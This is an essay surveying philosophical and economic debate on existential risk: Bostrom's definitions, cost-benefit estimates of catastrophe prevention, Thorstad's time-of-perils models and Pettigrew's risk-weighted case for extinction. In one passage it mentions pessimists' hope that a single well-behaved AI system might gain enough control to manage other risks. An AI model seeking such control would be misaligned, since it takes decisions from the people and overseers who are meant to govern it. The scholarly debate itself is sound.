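# Should existential risk be a political issue? Reasoning, bias and public deliberation about catastrophe

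## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, large asteroids and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who take these risks seriously disagree about how a society should decide what to do about them. Some think the decision should follow the calculation an unbiased agent would make. Bias here means judgement that departs systematically from a stated standard of correct reasoning. Others think the public should decide through argument and elections, whatever the faults of human judgement. For years this dispute took place mostly among philosophers and on internet forums. It became practical in 2026, when the risk of extinction from AI entered party politics in the United States.

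### Extinction and other permanent losses

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, genocide is local and terminal, and existential risks are global and terminal. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style world regime that lasted ten years, falls outside the category however much suffering it causes, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

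Extinction is the easy part of defining existential risk, because it means that no people are left. Other outcomes are harder to classify. Civilisation might collapse and never rebuild, perhaps because earlier generations had already burned the most accessible coal and oil. A small group might gain lasting control of the world and impose its narrow values on everyone after it. Or human culture might drift, slowly and irreversibly, until the things people now care about had gone. Bostrom counts all of these as existential disasters, along with a future in which people live on indefinitely but technology stops advancing. Many people would not call that stagnation a disaster. Bostrom concedes part of the difficulty, writing that nobody can identify some of these scenarios without first knowing what is desirable.

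Cremer and Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the dominant approach in the field defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value, and that it takes its idea of value from a utilitarian and transhumanist outlook. Roughly, that outlook adds up all the welfare there could ever be and expects technology to carry people far beyond their present limits. Most people do not share it. Existential risk can be defined without it, though. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* (2024), ask whether a catastrophe would permanently destroy people's ability to develop a sense of justice and to pursue their own idea of a good life. Extinction would do that, and so would an inescapable worldwide tyranny, but a halt in technology need not. The difference matters a good deal for politics, because a voter may be willing to pay heavily to prevent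 extinction without agreeing to pay for the future that utilitarians and transhumanists hope for.

### The agent without bias

Societies usually learn to handle a danger by suffering it a few times. Bostrom points out that this doesn't work for existential catastrophes, because nobody gets a second attempt. People have to act on estimates instead, and the standard tool for doing so is expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

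Suppose a city can afford one of two projects. A crash barrier will certainly save 5 lives. A flood wall will save 1,000 lives if a great storm comes, and the chance of the storm is 1 in 100. The barrier's expected value is 1 × 5 = 5 lives. The wall's is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 lives. Choosing by expected value favours the wall, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Bostrom reasons in the same way about the end of humanity. He thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but added that even 1% would deserve very serious attention, given what is at stake.

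Because people are bad at this sort of reasoning, the thought experiment uses an imaginary decision-maker that has exactly our evidence but makes none of the systematic errors that humans make. Its probabilities are coherent, so it never, for instance, rates a detailed story as more likely than the same story with a detail left out. The question is what this agent would do about a risk to everyone.

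"Our evidence" means the evidence people have when they make a decision. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because a decision can only rest on what people know at the time. An unbiased agent in 1945 would not have known the outcome either, so it would also have had to weigh that possibility.

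In this respect it differs from the ideal observer, a related but older idea in ethics. On ideal observer theories, an action is right exactly when an ideal observer would approve of it. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, names David Hume and Adam Smith as forerunners (scholars dispute how well the label fits them), Roderick Firth's 1952 article as the best-known defence, and R. M. Hare's "archangel" as a later version. Kawall (2013) explains that philosophers identify what commonly spoils moral judgement, such as false beliefs, missing information, inconsistency and favouring oneself, and then describe an observer free of it. Many make the observer omniscient.

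The unbiased agent of the existential risk debate is also based on the rational agent of decision theory, who has coherent probabilities and, on the orthodox account, picks the act with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much the agent values each outcome. The theory requires this agent to be consistent, but not impartial or even decent, so it can be entirely selfish. The unbiased agent combines this way of calculating with the ideal observer's freedom from human failings, which leaves it unclear which preferences count as biases. Caring more about one's own grandchildren than about strangers living ten thousand years from now might be a bias or a value, and the instruction to "remove every bias" does not settle which.

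Critics have also long objected that no human can take up such a viewpoint, which the feminist philosopher Donna Haraway called a "god-trick". Kawall answers that the ideal observer is a standard of rightness and was never meant as a procedure for deciding. People can predict what a bat will do without having sonar, and they can likewise judge fairly reliably what an ideal observer would approve of, using whatever methods work for them. One of those methods is conversation, since other people often notice prejudices that we can't see in ourselves. So a person could accept the unbiased agent as the standard for a good decision and still think that noisy public argument is the best way to get close to it. However, Kawall's confidence rests on ordinary cases, in which people know most of what matters. He grants that judgement will fail in some complex cases, and judging the chance that a new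 technology ends humanity is extremely complex.

### Three questions in one

The thought experiment bears on what the best decision is. People tend to bring in two further questions without noticing: which procedure is most likely to find that decision, and who has the right to make it for everyone else.

Whether a decision is correct, whether the people making it have the right to make it, and whether they use a good method are separate questions. Suppose some engineers steal a rocket and, without asking anybody, knock an asteroid off its course towards Earth. They made the best decision, but if they also had a right to make it, that right must come from something other than their success. A parliament that debates the asteroid for a month and votes to do nothing perhaps has the right to decide, but it makes the wrong decision. A government that tosses a coin may choose the correct policy,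 though nobody would recommend that method.

Bostrom moves in a few lines from what the best decision is to who has the right to make it. He imagines that some country refuses controls on tiny self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere. If persuasion fails, he argues, a powerful state or coalition should use force, even before that country has attacked anyone, because the need to save humankind overrides its sovereignty. He restricts this to cases when inaction would very probably lead to catastrophe. But the state that would use force will also be the one judging whether its case qualifies. The argument needs a further premise about whose estimate counts, which Bostrom does not supply.

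Porter and Gibbons keep the questions more separate. They start from John Rawls, the political philosopher who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls thought they would insist on equal political rights. Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would also badly want to survive, and that voters' ignorance, irrationality and short time horizons make it doubtful whether democracy always keeps existential risk as low as possible. This is a modest claim about procedure, since they say that nobody knows which system would do best and nobody can wait for a catastrophe to compare them. They conclude only that there is "some reason" to stop treating democracy as a requirement of justice. They do not weigh the other considerations in its favour, above all Rawls's argument that equal political rights support citizens' self-respect.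 Poor performance by voters is thus evidence in a dispute about legitimacy, meaning the right to make a decision that binds others, but it does not settle that dispute.

### Four things "political" can mean

Asking whether existential risk should be a political issue could mean one of four things. A risk can become political by getting onto the agenda, so that ministers and legislators spend time and money on it. It can become political when citizens or their representatives settle the matter by a vote. It can become a contest between parties, each defending its position against its opponents. And belief in the risk can come to follow party loyalty, so that you can guess from how people vote whether they think the danger is real.

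An asteroid strike is a good test case because the facts are fairly clear. According to Bostrom, an asteroid would probably need to be more than one kilometre across to cause human extinction, and more likely three to ten. Objects of a kilometre or more hit Earth about once every 500,000 years, and with enough warning, a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb could probably divert one. Suppose astronomers find a five-kilometre asteroid with a one in ten chance of hitting Earth in twelve years.

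A sensible citizen will want the government to take this up on the same day. The same citizen may well want elected representatives to settle what follows, because many of the decisions go beyond astronomy, such as how much to spend, whose rocket to use, and whether to accept a plan that might shift the point of impact from one continent to another. But the citizen will dread one party adopting the rocket as its flagship programme and the other campaigning against the cost, with the launch date moving after every election. It would be even worse if supporters of the second party began to doubt the orbit itself because their opponents believed in it. That need not happen, since two parties can fight for years over who pays for a rocket while all their voters accept the same orbit.

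So a person can consistently want public attention and a public vote while fearing party conflict and partisan belief. Whether a democracy can have the first two without the others is an empirical question that a thought experiment can't settle. The asteroid is also an easy case, because astronomers can compute its orbit and check one another's work. Few other existential risks can be calculated and checked nearly as well.

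A risk can become a government's top concern without a vote or democratic debate if it is treated as a matter of security. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, discuss proposals to treat existential risk this way. In the theory they draw on, calling something a threat to survival is already a political act, because it licenses exceptional measures that normal politics would not allow. They fear that a powerful few would then define both the danger and the "humanity" in need of protection.

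### How the debate began

When Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002, he wanted the public to know more about it so that "constructive political debate" about countermeasures could begin. He complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risk. He also called the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous, and warned against applying findings about personal dangers to human extinction.

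The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drafted *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006) as a chapter for the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It opens with the thought that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. If that is true, error is a more likely cause of catastrophe than malice, and errors of judgement are worth cataloguing. At a conference in New York in 2009, Yudkowsky asked why the country spent millions on football and so little on threats to its existence. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) answered that people disagree about what the existential threats are and how much to spend on them. These are partly questions of value, the reporter wrote, and "that is what politics and persuasion are for".

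Yudkowsky's readers distrusted politics, and his essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* had given them reasons to. It compares political arguments to soldiers, because even people who weigh evidence calmly at work support every argument on their own side and attack every one on the other. In 2009 a member of the forum LessWrong writing as ciphergoth pointed out in *The mind-killer* that this distrust was awkward, because almost anything one could do about existential risk meant changing the decisions of officials, businesses or large numbers of people, which is politics. One person replied that ordinary people have so little influence that politics is best regarded as entertainment. Another noted that perhaps a few hundred people in the world were working seriously on existential risk, so one more could make a real difference, and that Pasteur and Francis Bacon had changed the world without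 fighting elections. A sceptic listed drug prohibition and bank regulation among policies that had failed to prevent what they were meant to prevent.

The quarrel peaked in August 2010 with *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, by a mathematics graduate student who posted as multifoliaterose. He argued that when someone people don't find credible warns them of a danger, they become less willing to think about it, whether or not the warning is right. He said Yudkowsky had put off capable people in this way by making grand claims about the importance of his own work. Donations to Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, might therefore be raising the risk they were meant to reduce.

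Commenters on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* disagreed about which audience mattered. One would "rather have a few really good rationalists as allies" than a crowd of lukewarm ones. A newcomer asked why laypeople's awareness would matter if only specialists would build the machines. Someone answered that funding agencies, legislators, investors, military planners and students choosing a career might all matter. Commenters had little faith in Congress, but one saw an advantage in the subject's strangeness. As long as it had no obvious Democratic or Republican position, reformers could "pull the rope sideways", the economist Robin Hanson's phrase for pushing in a direction that neither side is already resisting.

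By October the student had published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, admitting that their later posts had neglected the tact recommended in the first. In a note added to the original post in 2014, the student stood by the concerns but gave them less weight, because they had rested on an unrepresentative picture of the institute. Existential risk drew wider attention anyway. Hobson and Corry record that in 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of AI companies to discuss it.

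## How an agent without bias would weigh the end of humanity

An agent without bias has to estimate the chance of extinction from indirect evidence, such as near misses in the Cold War. It also has to estimate how much a policy would lower that chance, what is at stake, and what the policy would cost. Its conclusion depends most on the stakes. If the agent counts only people alive today, its estimate of the stakes is moderate and fairly stable under different assumptions. If it also counts everyone who might live later, changing one assumption about the distant future can change the estimate more than a thousandfold.

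### The sum for people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley work out the first kind of figure for the United States. They use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money, valuing the benefits at what people would pay for them. American agencies have had to assess major regulations this way since the Reagan administration. Shulman and Thornley apply the method to the risk of a global catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not humanity later recovers.

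Most of the probabilities come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. For nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley use Ord's 5% chance of a full-scale war and assume it would kill 5 billion people. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in the century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

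The proposed policy package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, measures against accidental nuclear war, and research on AI safety. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion over ten years, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. They think the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Instead of deriving this number, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The claim is fairly modest, since it amounts to removing about a twentieth of the risk, but the whole calculation depends on it.

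The value of a statistical life is a way to express lives in money. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. This figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. Agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

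Shulman and Thornley take the lowest value, and the sum then goes like this:

- A cut of 0.1 percentage points, times five-ninths, times 330 million Americans, saves about 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Agencies count later benefits for less than immediate ones. At 7% a year, the highest standard rate, $1.27 trillion in ten years' time is worth $646 billion now.

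The benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost even though the calculation puts all the spending at the start of the decade and all the benefit at the end. Americans who are already alive would get about 80% of the years of life saved, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. With the figures Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are about twenty times the cost.

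The calculation also leaves out everyone who isn't American. An agent without bias would hardly exclude them, and they make up more than nine in ten of the people such a policy might save. In this respect the analysis is closer to the reasoning of a prudent national government than to that of the impartial agent in the thought experiment.

### How much depends on the risk estimates

At the lowest value per life, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so the first estimate of 0.1 doesn't leave much room for error. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 1% and Ord's other figures are right. The combined risk then falls from 17% to just under 9%. If the package removes the same share of this smaller risk, its benefit drops to about $320 billion, which is less than the $400 billion budget. Forecasters easily disagree about AI risk by as much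 as this 1% differs from Ord's estimate. The preferred estimate of 0.5 points would restore a wide margin, but it assumes that one country could remove more than a quarter of the world's risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI for $400 billion, which seems optimistic.

The case for the package looks much stronger when its parts are considered separately. Roughly $300 billion of the itemised $320 billion would go on pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley show that this spending can be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the yearly risk is around 1%. Cutting that risk by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points, would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the annual cost of the pandemic measures.

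AI safety gets at most $10 billion, although AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk. At $7 million per life, that spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. Even if Ord's estimate for AI is a hundred times too high, the spending would break even by removing about 15% of that smaller risk. Ord's 10% also assumed a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120, and many people now expect it far sooner. If they are right, this decade carries more of the century's risk than it would if the risk were spread evenly.

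So it hardly matters whose probabilities you believe when a precaution requires little sacrifice, but it matters a lot for something like a long halt to AI development, which might deprive people of new medicines and a good deal of economic growth. Such a halt could be clearly worthwhile at a 10% chance of catastrophe and not worthwhile at 0.1%.

### Counting the generations to come

In cost-benefit analysis of this kind, extinction is just the largest possible death toll. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. If only present lives count, the second war is about 1% worse than the first. Parfit thought it was many times worse, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. Longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often conclude that lowering existential risk is astronomically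 valuable. Many of them also think the risk is very high, and the two beliefs seem to support each other.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that they conflict. He grants the longtermists their ethics, including expected value and the full importance of future people, and questions the arithmetic. His starting point is a model that he takes from Ord and calls the Simple Model. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. After extinction nothing of value happens. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two centuries with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

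v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect to complete about four more centuries, so the future is worth only 4v, where v is the value of one century. If the risk is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999v.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. If humanity survives this century, it gets the value of the century itself plus that of the future beyond it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The policy raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it adds f × r × v/r. The r cancels, leaving fv.

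Halving this century's risk therefore adds 0.5v however large the risk is. At 20%, it raises the value of the future from 4v to 4.5v. At 1%, it raises it from 99v to 99.5v. When the risk is higher, the policy is more likely to prevent extinction this century, but humanity can then expect a shorter future, because the risk is also higher in later centuries.

The pessimist's case looks worse if we compare cuts of the same number of percentage points, which might be fairer because going from 20% to 10% is probably harder than going from 2% to 1%. Cutting the risk by one point adds 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%. Supposing that later centuries will be better than this one does not help the pessimist much either. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth nearly 50,000v when the risk is 0.2%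 per century, but only 4.5v when it is 20%. If every century is instead worth v, even a policy that somehow removed a tenth of the risk in every century for ever would add only five-ninths of v at the 20% level.

These values are small only compared with astronomical ones. Even half a century of life for all of humanity is enormously valuable. Suppose a package like Shulman and Thornley's lowered the risk of extinction from 20% to 19.9%. On the Simple Model that adds 0.005v, equivalent to half a year of everyone's existence, which seems good value for $400 billion. The model does undermine the practice of justifying minute reductions in risk by the size of the future. A project that cuts this century's risk by a trillionth adds a trillionth of v, and lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), an earlier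 version of the argument, says outright that the argument does little against measures whose benefits to people alive today are enough to justify their cost, and cites Shulman and Thornley's work as the example.

### If the danger is temporary

The result is very different if this century is unusually dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent technology powerful enough to destroy them and before they learn to control it. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one. If humanity survives this century, it gets the value of this century plus a future worth 999v, or 1,000v in total. An 80% chance of that is worth 800v. A policy that halves this century's risk raises the chance to 90% and the value to 900v, a gain of 100v compared with 0.5v under constant risk.

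How much it adds depends on how long the danger lasts and how safe the world becomes afterwards. With Thorstad's formula, and a risk of 20% in each dangerous century, halving this century's risk adds the following:

| How long the danger lasts | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10v | 100v | 1,000v |
| 2 centuries | 8v | 80v | 800v |
| 10 centuries | 1.8v | 14v | 135v |
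| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

Thorstad explains the bottom row with a comparison. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, should give up a great deal to survive the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a whole year will almost certainly die even if they eliminate today's risk, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

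So pessimists need to show that the danger is brief as well as great, and Thorstad doubts that they have. They attribute the danger to powerful technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Humanity might grow wiser, for instance by uniting. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a world government would have at most twenty times the stake in survival that their governments have now, and pessimists need a far larger reduction in risk than that would bring. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 for the century, against 1 in 6 for the total. A hostile AI or a deliberately spread pathogen might well reach Mars too.

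Thorstad counts an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner among the best for expecting risk to fall. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so a rich society should spend more and more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the dangers that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. A rocket that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, so Ord is wary of developing such rockets. Aschenbrenner's result also requires societies to divide their resources optimally, and pessimists themselves argue that they don't.

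These objections leave open the most important case, that AI could end the danger, for example if a single well-behaved system gained enough control to manage the other risks. Thorstad sets this possibility aside because the question is too large for one paper. But AI accounts for more than half of the total risk Ord estimates, and many pessimists also hope that it will later make humanity safe.

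### The replies to Thorstad

A commenter on the forum version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, suggested that cheap detection and sterilisation might stop pathogens, industry might recover easily from disruption, and trustworthy AI might enforce treaties for billions of years. The commenter thought humanity more likely than not to reach such a state if it survives, and objected that Thorstad's argument requires an implausible confidence, over 99%, that it never will.

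This holds up to a point. If we assign a 10% probability to the temporary danger described above, with later risk at 0.1%, and a 90% probability to constant risk, halving this century's risk adds about 10v. That is twenty times what it would add if risk were certain to stay constant. With a 1% probability of temporary danger, it adds only about 1.5v. But if the later risk is one in a million per century, even a 1% probability of temporary danger gives about 1,000v. The argument therefore depends on how low the later risk could be, and there is very little evidence about that.

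*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply, distinguishes dangers that continue from dangers that humanity faces only once. Nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist. The first superintelligent AI may be a one-time danger, and if nobody ever manages to build one, that danger never arises. An economist who assumes a constant yearly extinction rate will miss this distinction. Even the 0.1% a year used in the Stern Review on climate change implies less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The reply suggests a probability of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the answer was "just my subjective judgement".

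Another commenter on the forum version objected to the constant risk itself. A civilisation that has survived 79 centuries probably faced a low risk all along, rather than beating bad odds 79 times. Similarly, if you expected a team to win 30% of its games and it wins more than half, you should conclude that it was better than you thought.

That is correct, but it doesn't by itself make prevention more valuable. Suppose the risk is either 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century, with equal probability. The expected value of the future is then about 500v, but halving this century's risk adds only 0.5v in either case. A careless agent might multiply the average cut in risk, 5 percentage points, by the average value of the future and get 25v, which is fifty times too much. One participant in the discussion warned against this kind of "borrowing", which combines the large reduction in risk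 from the dangerous world with the long future from the safe one. The agent has to estimate how likely it is that the world is dangerous now *and* will be safe later.

In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked whether any leading longtermist had answered Thorstad. Philip Trammell replied in the thread that all of Thorstad's important arguments had been refuted before he made them. As an example, Trammell took another of Thorstad's papers and argued that giving money to asteroid monitoring does at least twice as much good in the long run as the best charity does in the short run, so long-term benefits can decide where to give a dollar. A critic pointed out that longtermists mostly give priority to AI, where nobody can predict the effects of a donation nearly as well, and that if AI is as dangerous as they believe, an asteroid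 survey may protect humanity for only a few decades before AI makes it irrelevant. This second objection repeats Thorstad's original point that each danger reduces the value of removing the others.

Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends the model to 20 scenarios, including ones with several dangerous periods and ones where the risk declines steadily. The value of prevention is finite in all of them and vast in only some. Defenders of astronomical value reply that vast value in some scenarios is enough to make the expected value vast. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites an estimate of 10⁵² future lives, and if that has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, the expected number is still 10⁴⁸. Even agents without bias can disagree about whether a rational agent must let so small a chance of so large a good outweigh everything else, a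 verdict known as fanaticism.

After this exchange, Thorstad can still defend an important conclusion, though a weaker one than the Simple Model suggests. A high risk this century isn't enough to show that prevention has astronomical value. Longtermists also have to defend a forecast about later centuries, which so far rests mostly on judgement.

### What a democracy could accept

Suppose the agent accepts the forecast, so that humanity's prospects are worth 1,000v if it survives this century. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points then adds 0.001 × 1,000v, or v, which is the value of the entire present century. The agent would in principle give up that much to achieve the reduction. In the cost-benefit analysis, a cut of the same size in the risk of global catastrophe was worth $646 billion to Americans.

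Longtermists want governments to spend more on preventing catastrophes, but the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed supports far more than that. Shulman and Thornley call this overshooting. A government that acted on the premise might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, many kinds of medical care, parks and the arts. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it, because most citizens would withdraw their support.

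This prediction about voters is plausible, but it doesn't show that the premise is false. An agent without bias might accept the premise and conclude that voters are making a terrible mistake, which raises the question of whether anyone would have the right to overrule them. Shulman and Thornley avoid that question by arguing that overruling voters would gain very little. They think a government that funded every precaution that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that accepted the longtermist premise.

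One of their reasons is that the best precautions are cheap enough to pass the test anyway. The other is that precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, adding the other would reduce it by only a quarter of a point more.

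The example shows why returns diminish, but "almost as much" depends on how quickly they diminish, and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk would remain. The claim may hold for pandemics, but it is more doubtful for AI, where the most effective measure could be slow and costly. If safety research can't keep up with more powerful systems, delaying those systems might prevent more catastrophes than everything else in the package. Whether a delay would pass the cost-benefit test would then depend on the disputed probabilities.

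The test also leaves out nearly all future people. A refuge that let a few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation might considerably reduce the risk of extinction, but it would save very few of the people alive today, so it does badly in an analysis based on their lives. Shulman and Thornley would account for future people by counting what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. In one precedent, the US Justice Department counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it, which Shulman and Thornley think would pay for extensive refuges.

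Under this proposal, future people matter only as much as living people choose. An impartial agent would probably call that a bias towards the present. A supporter of democracy might answer that living people pay the taxes and cast the votes, and that longtermists are free to persuade them to care more about future people.

Even the part of the programme that is in people's own interest has trouble getting support. According to Shulman and Thornley, the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and spending on preventing AI catastrophes was below $100 million a year. A safer world benefits everyone a little, but the people who campaign for it bear much of the burden themselves, and politicians gain little by taking it up. Shulman and Thornley hope that longtermists will do this work because they care about the outcome more than most people do.

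But the public may worry that longtermists with influence over government would push for more than the public wants. Shulman and Thornley therefore ask longtermists to commit to the ordinary test, with citizens' moral willingness to pay included, and not to lobby for more, either in private or after the government has funded everything that passes. Someone who believes that a tenth of a percentage point is worth a whole century would have a strong motive to break that promise, so Shulman and Thornley also suggest writing the test into executive orders and law.

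## Why two agents without bias can still disagree

Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis and Thorstad's models both rank policies by expected value. But an agent can have coherent probabilities, make no errors of reasoning and still rank policies in some other way. Two agents that both use expected value can also reach opposite conclusions, because they care about different things or started from different probabilities. The instruction "do what an agent without bias would do" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the agent's values, starting probabilities and method of ranking policies. With existential risk, these can determine whether the agent considers human survival good at all.

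### Two attitudes to one gamble

Suppose humanity can either go extinct painlessly or survive. Extinction is worth 0. Survival leads to a good future worth +100 with probability 0.6, and to a terrible one worth −100 with probability 0.4. (These values leave out, for now, what people alive today would lose.) The expected value of surviving is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20, so an agent who maximizes expected value wants humanity to survive.

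The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rule, risk-weighted expected utility, that allows a rational agent to care more about how badly things might go. The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the improvement a better outcome would bring, multiplied by a weight. Under expected value, the weight is the probability p of getting the improvement. Under Buchak's rule, it is a function of p that describes the agent's attitude to risk, and a cautious agent might use p². A 0.6 chance of avoiding the terrible future then has a weight of 0.36, so survival is worth −100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28, and this agent prefers extinction.

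The cautious agent agrees that the good future is more likely, and about how good or bad each future would be, so its caution isn't pessimism. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives an everyday case of the same attitude. Sheila, a birdwatcher, gets equal pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species to 49, yet it seems quite rational to choose the first. Whether Sheila is biased depends on whether the standard of correct reasoning is expected value or something more permissive, and we can't work out which standard to use by removing her biases.

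### Caution as an argument for extinction

Pettigrew applies Buchak's rule to a simple model of humanity's future. In the best case, 10 billion people at a time live in bliss for a billion years. In the worst case, the same number live in misery for as long, and the misery is exactly as bad as the bliss is good. The chance of bliss is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of misery is 1 in 10 million. There is a 1% chance that humanity goes extinct within a century, and otherwise the future is middling. Lowering the risk of extinction makes all the other futures proportionally more likely. Since bliss is a hundred times as likely as misery, an agent who follows expected value wants to lower that risk.

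Now suppose the agent weights probabilities by p to the power of 1.5, which is less cautious than p². The weight on bliss falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on misery rises to about 1 in 7 million. Misery now counts for nearly five times as much as bliss, so making both more likely does more harm than good. Pettigrew concludes that a person with this attitude and a longtermist's values should prefer to hasten extinction. A birdwatcher with this attitude, which is not especially timid, would swap a 50% chance of seeing 100 species for a guarantee of seeing about 35.

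However, small changes to the numbers reverse the conclusion. With a power of 1.3, which means swapping the gamble for about 41 species for certain, the agent wants to prevent extinction. The conclusion also holds only if bliss is very unlikely. If the chances of bliss and misery are 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, their ratio is unchanged, but the agent with a power of 1.5 now favours survival, because the rule shrinks moderate probabilities much less than tiny ones.

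Pettigrew also offers an argument meant for people who aren't cautious themselves. In one example, eight hikers are roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain, and the leader has to choose for all of them. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because someone who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so anyone who decides on their behalf should also be cautious.

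Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that the leader should turn back for a more familiar reason: the others have not consented to the danger. Consent also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without first finding out how the patient feels about risk in general. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that respecting people's attitudes means asking how good a gamble is for each person by that person's own standard. That question has no answer for someone who exists in only some of the outcomes, and this is true of nearly everyone with a stake in humanity's long-run future.

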